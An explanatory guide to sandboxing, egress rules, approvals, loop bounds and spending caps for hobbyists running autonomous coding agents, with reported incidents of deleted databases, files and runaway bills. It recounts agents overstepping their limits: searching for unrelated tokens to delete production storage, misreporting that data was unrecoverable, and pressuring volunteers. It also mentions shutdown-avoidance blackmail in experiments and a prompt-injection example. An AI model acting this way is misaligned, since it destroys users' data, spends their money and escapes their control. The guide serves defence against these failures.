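# Safe sandboxing defaults for hobbyists and small teams building autonomous agents

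## What is an autonomous agent, and what does a sandbox protect?

An autonomous agent is a program in which a language model repeatedly chooses an action, receives the result and chooses again. Each action, known as a tool call, is an ordinary computer operation such as running a command, editing a file or fetching a web page. Claude Code, from Anthropic, and Codex, from OpenAI, are programming agents that can run on a developer's own computer. Hobbyists and small teams now use agents to write software, search the web and buy services, often on a personal laptop and through an account billed to a personal credit card.

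Agents sometimes delete things their users wanted to keep, or spend money nobody meant to spend. One protection is a sandbox, which uses software outside the model to limit which files, network addresses and resources the agent's commands can use. Defaults are the settings that apply when the user hasn't chosen any, and they are usually the only protection when a newly installed agent first runs.

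### One turn of the loop

A language model on its own only produces text, so it needs a second program to get anything done. This program, called the agent framework or harness, sends the model input, reads its output and carries out the tool calls it requests. *Code as Agent Harness* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) counts the tools, the sandbox, the permission boundaries and the loop that repeats these steps among the harness's parts.

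Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, follows one small job through Codex. A developer asks for an architecture diagram in the project's README, the text file that introduces a project to newcomers. The turn then runs like this:

1. Codex assembles a prompt. It holds standing instructions, a list of the available tools, a description of the sandbox, the name of the current folder and, at the end, the developer's request. Codex sends all this to the model, which runs on a server elsewhere.
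2. The model's output contains a tool call: run `cat README.md`, a command that prints the file.
3. Codex runs the command on the developer's laptop and appends the printed text to the prompt.
4. Codex sends the longer prompt back to the model, which can now request another tool call, for instance an edit to the file.
5. When the model returns a plain message with no tool call in it, such as a note that the diagram is in place, the turn ends and the developer can type again.

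The model can act on the laptop only through step 3, so a check there can catch a bad command before it runs.

The loop has no fixed length. It stops when the model stops requesting tools, and Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn. Each call to the model includes the whole history. Suppose the first prompt is 10,000 tokens long (tokens are the fragments of text that models process) and every step adds 1,000. Ten steps then send 145,000 tokens, and a hundred steps send 5.95 million, about 41 times as many tokens for ten times as many steps. With caching, the provider reuses its computation for the unchanged start of the prompt, so the total computation grows closer to in proportion to the number of steps. Even so, a long run costs money, and a runaway loop, in which an agent repeats expensive steps with no limit that is certain to stop it, can keep costing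 money all night.

### Why a command has its user's permissions

Operating systems give permissions to user accounts. When one program starts another, the new program normally runs under the same account, and the system does not distinguish between a command that a person typed and one that a model generated. An agent running as a real user therefore "can do everything the user can do", as Wiesen writes in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows*.

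On a personal laptop, the command can read and delete the user's documents and every other project on the disk. It can connect to any address the user can. It can also read saved keys, the passwords and tokens that developers leave in configuration files and environment variables so that their tools can log in automatically. Anyone with a valid key can run up charges, because cloud providers and sellers of AI models bill the account holder for whatever is done with it. An agent's blast radius is everything it could damage or spend with the access it has at a given moment. The README job needed only one file, but without a sandbox its blast radius was the user's whole account.

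A sandbox limits what an agent can do. The operating system starts the agent's command with reduced permissions, and as Wiesen explains, every process that command starts has the same restrictions. According to OpenAI's Codex documentation, version-control tools, package managers and test runners all inherit them. An agent therefore cannot get around the restrictions by writing a script and running that instead.

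A sandbox protects whatever lies outside its boundary. The project folder is normally inside, because the agent has to edit it, so an agent can wreck a project without leaving its sandbox. Reading and writing may also have different limits. Under the Codex default that Wiesen describes, commands can read files almost anywhere but write only in the project folder, and they can't reach the internet unless the user allows it. A command may therefore be able to read a saved key but have no way to send it off.

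A sandbox can also cover only some of an agent's tools. Bolin points out that Codex's sandbox applies only to its own shell tool, which runs commands. Tools from MCP servers, which are separate programs that give an agent extra abilities through a common protocol, have to supply their own protection. Similarly, Claude Code's sandbox covers shell commands but not the built-in file tools or any MCP servers, according to Anthropic's documentation. No sandbox by itself limits the bill for tokens, because the framework must be able to reach the model whatever the commands are allowed to do.

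### Four reasons an agent may do harm

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action. It draws on an internal log of incidents with the company's own agents, and appeared around the March 2026 launch of auto mode, which lets a second model approve or block tool calls.

The most common theme in the log is the overeager action, a harmful step that the agent takes to help with the user's task but that goes beyond what the user authorised. In one case, an agent hit a login error partway through a job and, without asking for access, began searching environment variables and configuration files for other tokens that might work. Such actions are hard to catch partly because they look like ordinary problem-solving, and a tired engineer might do the same.

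An honest mistake is different because the agent has the facts wrong. For example, it might take a shared resource for a private one and misjudge how much damage it could do. In the entry that fits best, a user typed "cancel my job". The agent listed the jobs on a shared computing cluster and tried to delete the one with the closest name, which could have belonged to someone else.

In prompt injection, an attacker plants text in a page, file or tool result, and the agent follows that text instead of its user's instructions. None of the incidents Anthropic published from its log is of this kind, but Anthropic gives a hypothetical example in which an agent reads a file containing a request to post the project's secrets to a web address "for validation", and does so.

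The remaining reason is a misaligned model, one that pursues a goal of its own. Anthropic wrote at the time, "We don't currently see this in practice." It has reported similar behavior only in experiments, where models blackmailed a user to avoid being shut down.

Later events complicate the statement but do not quite overturn it. Anthropic investigated four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. It called the behaviour misaligned because the models explained away evidence that they were on the real internet and recklessly continued. It found no goals beyond the assigned task and thought such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) concerns a separate case at the UK AI Security Institute, where Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that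 affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 test runs.

Someone setting up an agent at home can't block its internet access just by telling it in the prompt that it has none. In the four incidents, the models' prompts stated that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Anthropic believes that none of the four would have happened if the isolation had worked.

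For a hobbyist, the first two causes deserve the most attention because they need no attacker and can affect people with nothing worth stealing. Anthropic tuned its classifier to those two because it had real examples of them. The published entries show that these failures happen, but they include no counts and come from professional engineers at an AI company, so they don't show how often the failures happen to anyone else. Anthropic observes that blocking the action is the defence in every case. A boundary that keeps a command away from the user's keys works whether the agent looked for them out of overeagerness, by mistake or on a stranger's instructions.

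### Five places for a limit

The sandbox surrounds the process. It should also enforce the rules for egress, the network traffic leaving the agent's environment. These rules are usually an allowlist, which permits listed traffic and blocks everything else.

Approval checks are another kind of limit, applied before each action. An approval prompt asks a person to allow or refuse one tool call, and an approval classifier is a second model that makes that decision instead. In bypass mode, tool calls run with no approval check. OpenAI treats the sandbox and approvals as separate controls. The sandbox sets the technical boundary, and the approval policy determines when Codex must stop and ask before crossing it. The two are easy to confuse because tools often present them on the same settings screen.

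The loop can include a bound, a fixed limit on steps, time, tokens or money that ends a run whatever the model does. Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *Externalization in LLM Agents*, warn that a loop without explicit control can run indefinitely. They report that the frameworks companies run in production cap the number of steps, the cost of each step, the running time and how many levels deep agents may start other agents.

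The company that bills for the model or the cloud server can enforce a hard cap, refusing further requests once spending reaches the limit. An alert only notifies the user, who may be asleep. Because the billing company enforces the cap, it still works when the software on the laptop malfunctions.

Last, a limit can apply to a credential, which is a key or token that a service accepts as proof of identity. The service controls what each credential allows. If a token allows the agent to read a code repository but not change it, the agent cannot use that token to delete anything there, no matter why it tries.

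Two failures show why these places are not interchangeable. In the first, from Anthropic's log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of a project's code), and the agent issued a command to delete the copies on the remote server. The second is a hypothetical but ordinary runaway loop, in which an agent retries the same failing test all night.

| Where the limit sits | Remote branches deleted in one command | A failing test retried all night |
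|---|---|---|
| Around the process | Helps only if the sandbox blocks the code server, which the agent may need for other work | No effect, since the test runs inside the boundary |
| Before each action | Helps if the person or classifier notices that the user never mentioned the remote copies | Unlikely to help, since each retry looks harmless |
| Inside the loop | No effect, since the damage takes a few steps | Ends the run at the bound |
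| At the company that bills | No effect, since deletion costs nothing | Refuses further model calls at the hard cap |
| On the credential | The server refuses if the token cannot delete branches | Helps only if the key for the model has a budget of its own |

Only the credential has an answer to both failures, and it takes two different keys to give it.

### What differs for one person or a small team

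In a large company, someone other than the agent's user can set these limits. Zhou and colleagues describe layered settings for the user, the project and the organisation, in which individual projects cannot override the organisation's cost ceilings and data rules. In Claude Code, an administrator can use managed settings to enforce the sandbox for every developer. OpenAI (2026), in *Running Codex safely at OpenAI*, writes that security teams need to govern what agents can access and when a human must approve, and need telemetry, automatic records of activity, to explain what an agent did. Someone working alone is the developer, the administrator and the security team, and probably spends most of their time on development.

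The lack of a test environment creates a more direct risk. Anthropic's log includes an attempt to run migrations, which change a database's structure, on a production database, the one real users depend on. A side project may have only a live database, whereas a company with a separate test copy can have agents use that and keep the production password out of their reach.

A work laptop holds the employer's code and keys. A personal one may also hold family photographs, a browser logged in to a bank, and tokens for every project its owner has started. An agent's job may need none of these, but each one enlarges its blast radius. The bill goes to one person's card, and there is no finance department to notice an odd charge or dispute it with the supplier.

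Small teams share a repository and a cloud account, so one member's agent can destroy everyone's work. They may also have no one responsible for setting a policy for agents.

Defaults therefore matter more for these users. A company can review and overrule a vendor's default before most of its developers encounter it, but a person working alone gets the vendor's default until they change it. In Claude Code, for example, the default was still an approval prompt for every file write and every shell command when Anthropic published its launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), on 24 March. Under the plan in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), as updated in October, an automated check replaces that prompt for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans, while administrators at Enterprise customers get an email before the change reaches them. Anthropic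 reports that in its own testing the new default catches more dangerous commands than manual review, so individuals may well be better off, even though they did not choose it. The sandbox in the same product is off until someone turns it on, so a user who has never heard of it works without one.

A default can also be so strict that users turn it off. Wiesen recalls that before OpenAI built its Windows sandbox, Codex users on Windows had to either approve nearly every command, even those that only read a file, or switch to Full Access, which removed both approvals and restrictions. At a company, an administrator may have disabled Full Access, but a hobbyist at home has no administrator to do that.

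## What have agents destroyed by mistake?

Agents have deleted production databases, project folders, home directories and family photographs while doing routine work for their own users, with no attacker involved. The best-known early case happened in July 2025, when Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run software companies, was building an app on Replit, a service that writes and hosts software from plain-language instructions. He wrote on X that Replit's agent had deleted the app's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives, after he had told it to change nothing. The agent also reported that the data could not be restored, but he tried Replit's rollback feature and it worked. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and promised to separate development and production databases automatically.

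### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS, a small company that makes reservation, payment and vehicle-tracking software for car rental firms, lost its production database on Friday 24 April 2026. Its founder, Jer Crane, described the loss about 30 hours later in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

Crane was using Cursor, a programming tool, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was doing a routine job in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing changes. When it ran into a credential mismatch, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of disk storage that PocketOS rented from its hosting company, Railway. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, and it didn't have a token that would authorize the deletion, so it searched for one.

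Reports differ on which credential the agent found. Crane says it was a token for Railway's command-line tool, in a file unrelated to the task. The token had been created so that PocketOS could add and remove custom domains (the web addresses of its services), and Crane did not know that it could do anything else. Railway did not restrict tokens by operation or environment, so a token made for domain names could also delete production storage.

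The agent then sent Railway one web request containing the token, the instruction `volumeDelete` and the volume's ID. Railway did not ask for confirmation. The volume held production data, and Railway stored the volume's backups on the volume itself, so the request deleted both. Crane says this took nine seconds.

When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent produced the "confession" in his title, writing that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had checked neither the volume's ID nor Railway's documentation. This is weak evidence of the cause, because a model asked to explain itself generates more text, which may not match what led to the command. The guess is, however, consistent with the request the agent sent. One of the rules the agent said it had broken forbade destructive commands in git, a version-control system, so it didn't cover deleting a storage volume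 through a web service. Crane also had his own project rules, and he concludes that instructions in a prompt are only advice.

In Anthropic's terms, the deletion was both an overeager action and an honest mistake about what the volume contained.

When Crane posted, the newest backup PocketOS could restore was three months old. On the Saturday morning, firms had no record of the people arriving to collect cars, and Crane spent the day rebuilding bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Railway later recovered the data, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*.

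Railway already had a safeguard against this kind of accident, but only in its dashboard, the company's web control panel. A customer who deletes a volume there has 48 hours to change their mind, Abdelwahab explains on Railway's blog. The API, the interface that other programs use, deleted volumes immediately. Another customer had lost a volume on 13 April, whatever the cause, and in the forum thread *Postgress volume lost* a Railway employee explained that deletion through the same API call was permanent and that the documentation warned of this. After the PocketOS incident, Railway extended the 48-hour delay to the API.

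PocketOS was also lucky that the agent deleted a whole volume, because Railway keeps a snapshot for that case. In another thread on Railway's forum, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a customer who had erased the contents of a database asked for the same recovery. The customer was told that the two situations were very different, because this data had been deleted inside a volume that still existed.

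### A live database in place of a disposable one

Three months later, an agent deleted data from a hobbyist's working database. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026), on 28 July a developer had Claude Opus 5 repairing the schema of a personal project (the definition of its tables and columns). The developer, who posted on Reddit under a pseudonym, had given the agent access to the production database, hosted on Supabase, and was running it in a Claude Code mode called ultracode. One report on the incident describes the developer as a self-declared "vibe coder", someone who builds software mainly by telling a model what to make.

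The destructive command was `prisma migrate diff`. Prisma is a tool for managing databases, and this command compares two versions of a schema and lists the differences, but the way it makes the comparison can be dangerous. Prisma's *Stop your AI agent dropping your database* describes how the classic version of the tool replays a project's whole history of changes in a second, disposable "shadow database" to work out what the real one should look like. Prisma usually creates and deletes the shadow database itself, but hosting companies often don't allow that, so users have to supply one by hand.

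The agent supplied the address of the production database. Prisma treated that database as disposable and dropped all 22 of its tables.

According to the developer's post, which gives only a rough timing, the database was gone within ten minutes of the developer first trying Claude Code. The developer complained that earlier models had worked on the same project without wiping anything. Most of the content was later recovered or rebuilt.

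This agent arguably stayed within its task, and it did not search for a key. Its user had asked it to work on that database and had given it the means, but it put one address in the wrong place. A person asked to approve the command would have seen a request for a comparison, with the misplaced address easy to miss among the options.

A user of Google's programming agent, Antigravity, reported a similar loss in *Critical Bug Report*, a post on Google's developer forum. The user was trying to connect the agent, running Gemini 3.1 Pro, to Supabase to sort out administrator access to an app in beta testing. The connection failed, and the user stopped the command and then found the database empty. When asked, the agent said it had deleted every table while trying to reset the administrator's password. The app had only a few active clients, and the user began recovering their information by hand.

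### Folders that lead somewhere else

An agent can destroy files on its user's own computer without any key. In September 2026 a developer wrote on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. The developer has since removed the post, so the main public account is now TechRadar's *Do not let programs run commands on your machine*, published on 25 September. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* gives the sequence of events, but it summarises TechRadar and doesn't independently confirm the account.

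The agent was repairing software that analyses historical stock-options data and had successfully finished most of the work. One remaining job was to rebuild a testing environment containing junctions, which on Windows look like folders but point to folders elsewhere on the disk. Removing a junction deletes only the pointer, but deleting its contents deletes the files in the folder it points to. The agent treated the junctions as ordinary folders and followed them out of the testing environment into the live project.

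The deletion also damaged the project's Git repository so badly that its history couldn't be recovered. Git normally stores earlier versions in a hidden folder inside the project, which protects against a bad edit but does little to help if the whole project folder is deleted. Reddit commenters criticised the developer for not having a remote copy.

On Macs and Linux machines, the tilde character (`~`) has caused comparable damage. The shell, the program that interprets typed commands, treats it as the user's home folder. Willison (2025) quotes Claude's diagnosis of a case in which Claude Code ran `rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/`. The first three items were folders with ordinary project names, but the last was the home folder, and the command deleted most of the contents of the user's Mac.

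Docker's *Coding Agent Horror Stories* describes a variant from November 2025, in which Claude Code mistakenly created a folder named `~` and later tried to delete it with `rm -rf ~`. The shell replaced the tilde with the path of the real home folder before running `rm`. Docker sells sandboxes, so it has a commercial reason to collect such stories, but anyone who knows the shell can confirm that it works this way.

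Two users of the Codex app reported large data losses in an OpenAI forum thread titled *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*. One had redirected Downloads, Documents and other personal folders to the D: drive, then asked Codex to move some downloaded source code there too. That user lost about 240 GB from Downloads and other folders. The other had told Codex to delete unnecessary files from a project folder, but it deleted about 700 GB from the C: drive instead.

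Agents can also destroy files during jobs that don't involve programming. According to Docker, the investor Nick Davidov used Claude Cowork, Anthropic's general-purpose agent, to organise his wife's desktop in early 2026. He gave it permission to delete only temporary Office files, but it deleted a folder holding 15 years of family photographs, at least 15,000 files.

### What the losses have in common

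| Loss | How test and live got mixed up | How the agent had access | Where the backup was | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | Development and production were not kept apart | Built into the service | In Replit's rollback feature, which worked | No figure published |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | A staging task deleted a production volume | A token in an unrelated file | On the deleted volume, though Railway had its own snapshot | 9 seconds |
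| Personal project on Supabase, July 2026 | The live database served as the disposable one | The developer granted it | Unclear, but most content came back | Within 10 minutes of first use |
| Stock-options software, September 2026 | Junctions joined the test folder to live files | The user's own file permissions | Git history damaged, no remote copy | 103 seconds |

All four incidents involved confusion between test and live systems. The developers meant to keep the two separate, but nothing on the machine enforced it. At PocketOS, the task was described as staging work, but the token worked everywhere. In the September incident, the developer's own junctions already linked the test folder to locations outside it. An agent may reasonably infer from what it has seen that it is working on something disposable, and then it has little reason to be careful.

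PocketOS is the only loss in the table that involved a stray token, although an agent in Anthropic's log also went looking for tokens. In the other three losses, the agent used access it already had, so clearing old keys off the laptop would not have helped the developer in July or the one in September.

Whatever destroyed the original data could often reach the backups too. Crane describes Railway's volume backups as a copy in the same blast radius as the data. They would have helped with a corrupted table but were useless once the volume was gone. Railway also held a copy that Crane's token could not delete. That copy saved PocketOS, though Crane had not known he could count on it.

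A user can sometimes stop a file-by-file deletion partway, if they are watching and understand what is on the screen. The Codex user who lost 700 GB noticed only when "permission denied" errors appeared, and by then the agent was deep in the system's own folders. Deleting a volume or resetting a database takes a single command, so there may be nothing left to interrupt. The Antigravity user did stop the command, but that didn't prevent the loss.

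### Why nobody knows how often this happens

In October 2026, news reports attributed the loss of a finished reality show season to an agent before anyone had established that an agent was involved. The Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet reported, citing unnamed sources, that the production company Mastiff had given an AI agent access to the server holding *The Challenge Sverige*, and that the agent had deleted the season. Örn (2026), in *TV4 skjuter upp premiär*, summarised the report the same day, along with the reply from the broadcaster, TV4, which confirmed a "technical breakdown" but said it knew nothing about any AI. The loss came five weeks before the premiere on 22 November, as Prada (2026) noted in *Did AI Really Delete This Reality Show’s Entire Season*, and no backup of the edit was available.

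TV4 investigated reports that an AI agent had deleted a reality series' edit and found human error with no AI involved, according to Priestley (2026), in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*. TV4's programme director, Mia Lindqvist, attributed the problem to a failed backup. The raw footage survived, so the producers can cut the season again, and it will air in 2027. The earlier reports did not give the command, the duration or the agent's task. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* suggested only that the agent might have been managing files.

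TV4 commissioned the programme, so it is not a neutral investigator. But a named executive has given its finding on the record, while the claim that an agent was responsible relies on anonymous sources. Nobody disputes the deletion or the failed backup, but this evidence is too weak to count the loss among the things agents have destroyed.

The largest attempt so far to count incidents of damage by agents comes from Cyera, a company that sells data-security software and benefits when businesses worry about agents. In *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, Halamish and Tokarev (2026) started with 7,246 publicly reported AI incidents from September 2023 to May 2026, drawn from the AI Incident Database, OECD trackers, AI safety research, the security press and online discussions. They used a series of prompts to have Claude Opus 4.7 clean the records, pick out the relevant ones and group them, and their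 team then reviewed the results by hand. This left 344 incidents that they considered verified and relevant to businesses. In 188 of those, an autonomous system had harmed a company's production systems with no attacker involved.

Halamish and Tokarev classified 137 incidents as real-world damage. The largest group, 65 incidents, involved deleted data or destroyed code, mostly by programming agents. Nearly all of the agents had access to a shell or a code repository and ran without a confirmation step before destructive commands. The other incidents were service outages, silent data corruption and financial harm, including runaway bills.

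The totals need some caution. A chart in the same report gives 69 deletions instead of 65, and its four groups add up to 138. The three main categories add up to 218 incidents, which matches neither the 188 nor the 344, and Halamish and Tokarev don't explain the difference. Some of their examples also stretch the definition, such as robotaxis that stopped in traffic and a customer-service chatbot whose records were exposed through a publicly accessible database, which is a different problem from an agent running a bad command. Some of the supposedly corporate cases look like private ones, such as a user whose agent moved about 1,446 USDT, a digital currency pegged to the dollar, between two trading accounts without permission. They also say PocketOS permanently lost some recent data, which seems to conflict with Railway's recovery of it.

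Even a perfect count of deletions could not show how likely an agent is to delete something, because nobody has published how many times people ran agents with the power to delete files over the same period. The 65 deletions would amount to one in about 154,000 sessions if people ran 10 million sessions, or one in about 15 million if they ran a billion. If only one loss in a hundred became public, both risks would be a hundred times higher.

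Many losses probably go unreported, and those that are reported are not a random sample. People are more likely to post about losing a database or 15 years of photographs than about losing an afternoon's work that they could redo. Companies also have reasons to keep quiet. Halamish and Tokarev acknowledge that their collection favours public and dramatic incidents, and they expect leaked secrets and excessive permissions to go unreported most often because they may leave no visible damage.

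The same problem affects their trend. They found 27 cases from January to November 2025 and a sharp rise from December, which they attribute to companies letting agents do more unattended. That may well be part of the reason, but the number of people using agents was also growing, and after a few famous cases both victims and journalists knew that people would want to read about a deleted database. The number of reports can't show how much each of these contributed to the rise.

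The cases above also don't show which agent is most prone to deleting things. Claude Code appears in more of them than any other agent, but that might be because it deletes things more readily or because it has more users who give it shell access and write about the results on Reddit.

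## How do agent loops run away, and what have they cost?

An agent can run up a large bill without any command failing. The better-documented cases involving individuals cost between a few hundred dollars and about $6,500. People also cite a $30,000 bill that may not have involved a loop at all, and a $47,000 bill reported only by a company selling a remedy. Some of these agents kept repeating a step, while others followed a plan that was far too expensive from the start.

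### Five large servers for a hobby network

*AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (Lan Tian, 2026) describes an incident on DN42, a network where hobbyists practise running the technology behind the internet's backbone. On 9 May 2026, an account called JertLinc3522 opened a request in DN42's code repository. The account introduced itself as an AI agent whose user wanted it to join and index the network. It asked the administrators to handle the registration because its instructions barred it from writing code in git repositories. It set a deadline of the following week, when the Amazon Web Services (AWS) key its user had provided would expire.

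The maintainers told the agent to read the registration guide and ask its user for permission to write code. The user agreed, and later that day the agent submitted a registration with a plan to scan the network every hour, according to *An AI Agent Burned $6,531 on AWS to Scan a Hobby Network* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of Lan Tian's post. The agent had chosen five AWS m8g.12xlarge servers for the scans, and it added load balancers and other services. Each server had 48 virtual processors and a 22.5 Gbps connection, according to InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026). Many DN42 members connect at 1 Gbps or less.

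The agent proposed to scan a block of about 2^120 addresses, which no number of servers could have done. One DN42 member estimated that even at 100 Gbps, scanning a single standard subnet would take on the order of a thousand years, and the block contains about 72 quadrillion subnets of that size. A sensible scan would have been cheap and probably welcome. According to the same post, DN42 members often scan the network, but they usually announce it first, let others opt out and keep the rate reasonable.

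The agent built its servers with CloudFormation, an AWS service that creates everything listed in a template. It then applied the template repeatedly, creating another full set of servers each time. One member later complained about "30 aws servers", which would be six copies of the original five, though this was a passing remark and not a count. The servers stayed on, and the agent used their cost to hurry the volunteer maintainers, reminding them that the servers were "already provisioned and standing by, consuming credits with each passing hour".

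Once the members decided that the agent meant harm, they also ran up the bill on purpose by wasting its tokens and AWS resources. They asked it to calculate how long its scan would take and sent it through an absurd opt-out procedure, which ended with the agent building a website that listed members' "happiness level". It's unclear how much of the bill came from this and how much from the duplicated servers.

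The operator shut the agent down after about 24 hours, by which time AWS had charged their card $6,531.30, or roughly $272 an hour. AWS later reduced the bill to $1,894. The community estimated that a server costing $5 a month could have handled the workload. The operator asked the DN42 mailing list for donations towards the bill, and promised to give the next agent a restricted AWS key and limit its scans to 100 Mbps.

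Outsiders can't check most of this. Logan Kelly, writing for the software vendor Waxell, found that viewing the original request requires a login and that the donation email is missing from the public archive. The case therefore depends on Lan Tian's account and the operator's statements about the bill.

If the account is right, most of the cost probably came from rented machines rather than the model. A rented server keeps charging by the hour whether or not the agent takes another step, so a limit on steps could have prevented some of the duplicates but would not have switched off the servers already running.

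### A batch job that moved to a different bill

In July 2026 a developer split a large image and video analysis job among ten Codex sessions running on a ChatGPT subscription. *My codex session hit its subscription limit*, the developer's post on OpenAI's developer forum, describes how one session wrote scripts that called OpenAI's API, which charges by the token. The scripts took their API key from the `.env` file where the developer's application kept its settings. The developer first wrote that this file was in the session's working folder, but later corrected the location to the top of the repository, a few levels up.

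On 19 July the scripts made 1,917 requests and used 62.2 million tokens, costing about $453. They could also call Google's Gemini, and there were charges on the Gemini key in the same file that day. The developer's live application used that key as well, so the agent's share of those charges is unknown. OpenAI automatically charged the developer's card three times, for $329.25 in total, and the July bill came to $812.47 although the developer had set a $600 limit.

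The developer had instructed the session to keep working until its batch was complete. They had banned the ChatGPT website but hadn't mentioned the API, because they had no plans to use it. They were used to Claude Code, which in their experience had always asked before spending money, and assumed Codex would do the same.

The developer says the session ran out of subscription quota and then switched to the API, but the line numbers in the post leave some doubt about that order. The scripts appear in the first 1,103 lines of the saved transcript, while the quota message comes at the end, after line 4,430. The session may have hit its limit once before the saved part begins, or it may have been using the paid API while it still had quota. An instruction to stop when the quota runs out would help only in the first case. The billing records show a day of heavy API use through one key, and OpenAI's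 support staff confirmed that the company bills calls from local scripts separately from the subscription.

This was strictly a long queue rather than a loop, since the work would have ended with the batch. The scripts made many requests, averaging about 32,000 tokens each. Codex's log did not record these requests because the scripts ran as separate processes. A framework that counts tool calls can therefore record a single call to run a script that makes hundreds of paid requests.

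### Two larger bills

On 14 May 2026 The Register reported a bill of about $30,000 for using Claude through Amazon Bedrock, an AWS service that offers models from several developers. According to the newsletter Last Week in AWS, the bill was a surprise because the charges were hard to see. AWS bills for Claude on Bedrock through its Marketplace, and its tool for flagging unusual spending, Cost Anomaly Detection, did not monitor Marketplace charges. Promotional credits also covered the cost for weeks before an invoice arrived.

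AWS disclosed this gap in its documentation at the time, with Claude on Bedrock as an example, but a customer who had the tool switched on could easily have assumed that it covered the whole bill. On 19 August, AWS (2026) extended the tool to Claude and other outside models on Bedrock, so it might now catch a similar rise. Ordinary use that cost more than expected could have gone unnoticed in the same way, even with no loop or agent involved.

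Theft can also produce bills of this size. InfoQ describes a three-person agency that normally paid AWS $10 to $15 a month and was charged $14,000 in a single day after attackers stole its keys and used them to run Claude on Bedrock. Limits on the agency's own software would not have stopped them. InfoQ pairs this case with DN42 because AWS's billing data can be up to a day behind, and both customers learned of the spending from a card charge.

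The most repeated figure is $47,000 in 11 days. In the usual version, four agents built with LangChain, a popular framework, were researching market data. Two of them began asking each other for clarification, neither had a rule for ending the exchange, and it continued until someone noticed.

*The $47,000 AI Agent Mistake Nobody Saw Coming*, a newsletter for automation agencies, traces the story to the engineer Teja Kusireddy and an article titled *We Spent $47,000 Running AI Agents in Production*. ZenML's *Production Deployment Challenges and Infrastructure Gaps for Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025) attributes the same events to the company GetOnStack. After the loss, GetOnStack started developing a platform to prevent such failures, and ZenML points out that the account also promotes that platform.

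The published numbers are also inconsistent. *What $47,000 Taught Us About Deploying Multi‑Agent AI Systems*, a first-person version reposted by Data Party THU, gives weekly costs rising from $127 in the first week to $18,400 in the fourth. ZenML gives $891 and $6,240 for the weeks in between. The four weeks add up to $25,658, which leaves $21,342 of the $47,000 unexplained. The loop doesn't fit the timing of the costs very well either. If it lasted 11 days and ended late in the fourth week, it began in the third, after weekly spending had already risen sevenfold.

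Later versions are more detailed and more confident. *The Agent That Spent $47K on Itself* notes that the original mentions only "four LangChain agents", and that the news site Tech Startups gave them separate roles when it covered the story in November 2025. The newsletter narrates the exchange between an "Analyzer" and a "Verifier" turn by turn. By August 2026, *When Two AI Agents Talk to Each Other for Eleven Days* (Goryachev, 2026) called the episode a "real documented incident" and said the task should have taken an afternoon.

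Two agents can certainly get stuck like this, and there's no sign that GetOnStack invented the loss. The case illustrates the mechanism reasonably well, but it's a poor guide to the cost because the amount comes from one source with a product to sell, and the weekly figures add up to only a little over half of that amount.

### What 110 bug reports can show

Bug reports offer a wider view than individual stories. *Token Budgets* (Khan, June 2026) catalogues 63 confirmed incidents of overspending in agent frameworks and related tools, from 21 projects between 2023 and April 2026. It also tests one way to enforce a budget.

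Khan began with GitHub projects with at least 1,000 stars, a rough measure of popularity. Each project also needed either a setting for cost or token limits or a report about runaway costs. Khan then searched the projects' bug trackers for terms such as "budget", "infinite loop" and "runaway". The search found 167 candidates, of which 110 met the criteria. These were the 63 incidents, 28 cases in which a maintainer acknowledged a missing or broken limit, 14 requests for a budget feature and five borderline cases.

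Khan sorted all 110 entries by mechanism:

| Mechanism | Entries | Frameworks |
|---|---|---|
| Retry loop | 27 | 12 |
| Poor visibility of costs | 22 | 9 |
| Growing context | 13 | 7 |
| Storage that multiplies usage | 13 | 5 |
| No budget feature | 12 | 6 |
| Delegation to several agents | 11 | 6 |
| Settings for the provider silently dropped | 6 | 3 |
| Images and other media that multiply usage | 6 | 2 |

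Delegation can cause overspending even when a budget looks sound. If several agents check the same balance at the same moment, it may cover each request individually but not all of them together. A single media item can also cause an overrun. In one report, an image encoded as text exceeded the model's context limit by a factor of 31.

Retry loops make up 27 of the entries, about a quarter, but the table includes feature requests and maintainers' comments, so these 27 don't necessarily all describe someone losing money. The categories are also uncertain, and Khan describes the eight mechanisms as exploratory. When a second rater sorted the entries independently, agreement on the mechanisms was only moderate, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.44 (0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means complete agreement). The raters reliably recognised poor visibility of costs (0.78) and media (0.65),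 but the other categories were harder to tell apart.

Agreement was much better, at 0.837, on whether an entry was a fixed bug, an unfixed bug, a maintainer's comment or a feature request. But this doesn't quite confirm the headline count of 63. Those labels put 82 entries in the two bug categories, and Khan acknowledges that nobody can recover the 63 from them. That count depends on a further judgement about which reports describe a real overrun.

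The catalogue is good evidence that overspending recurs in independently developed software. It can't show how common overspending is, since Khan selected projects partly because they had the problem. To reduce this bias, Khan also looked at 20 projects chosen only for their popularity and found possible cases in 12 of them. One person classified everything in that sample, reading only the title and first comment for most of the cases. As with the published deletions, nobody knows how many runs went without trouble.

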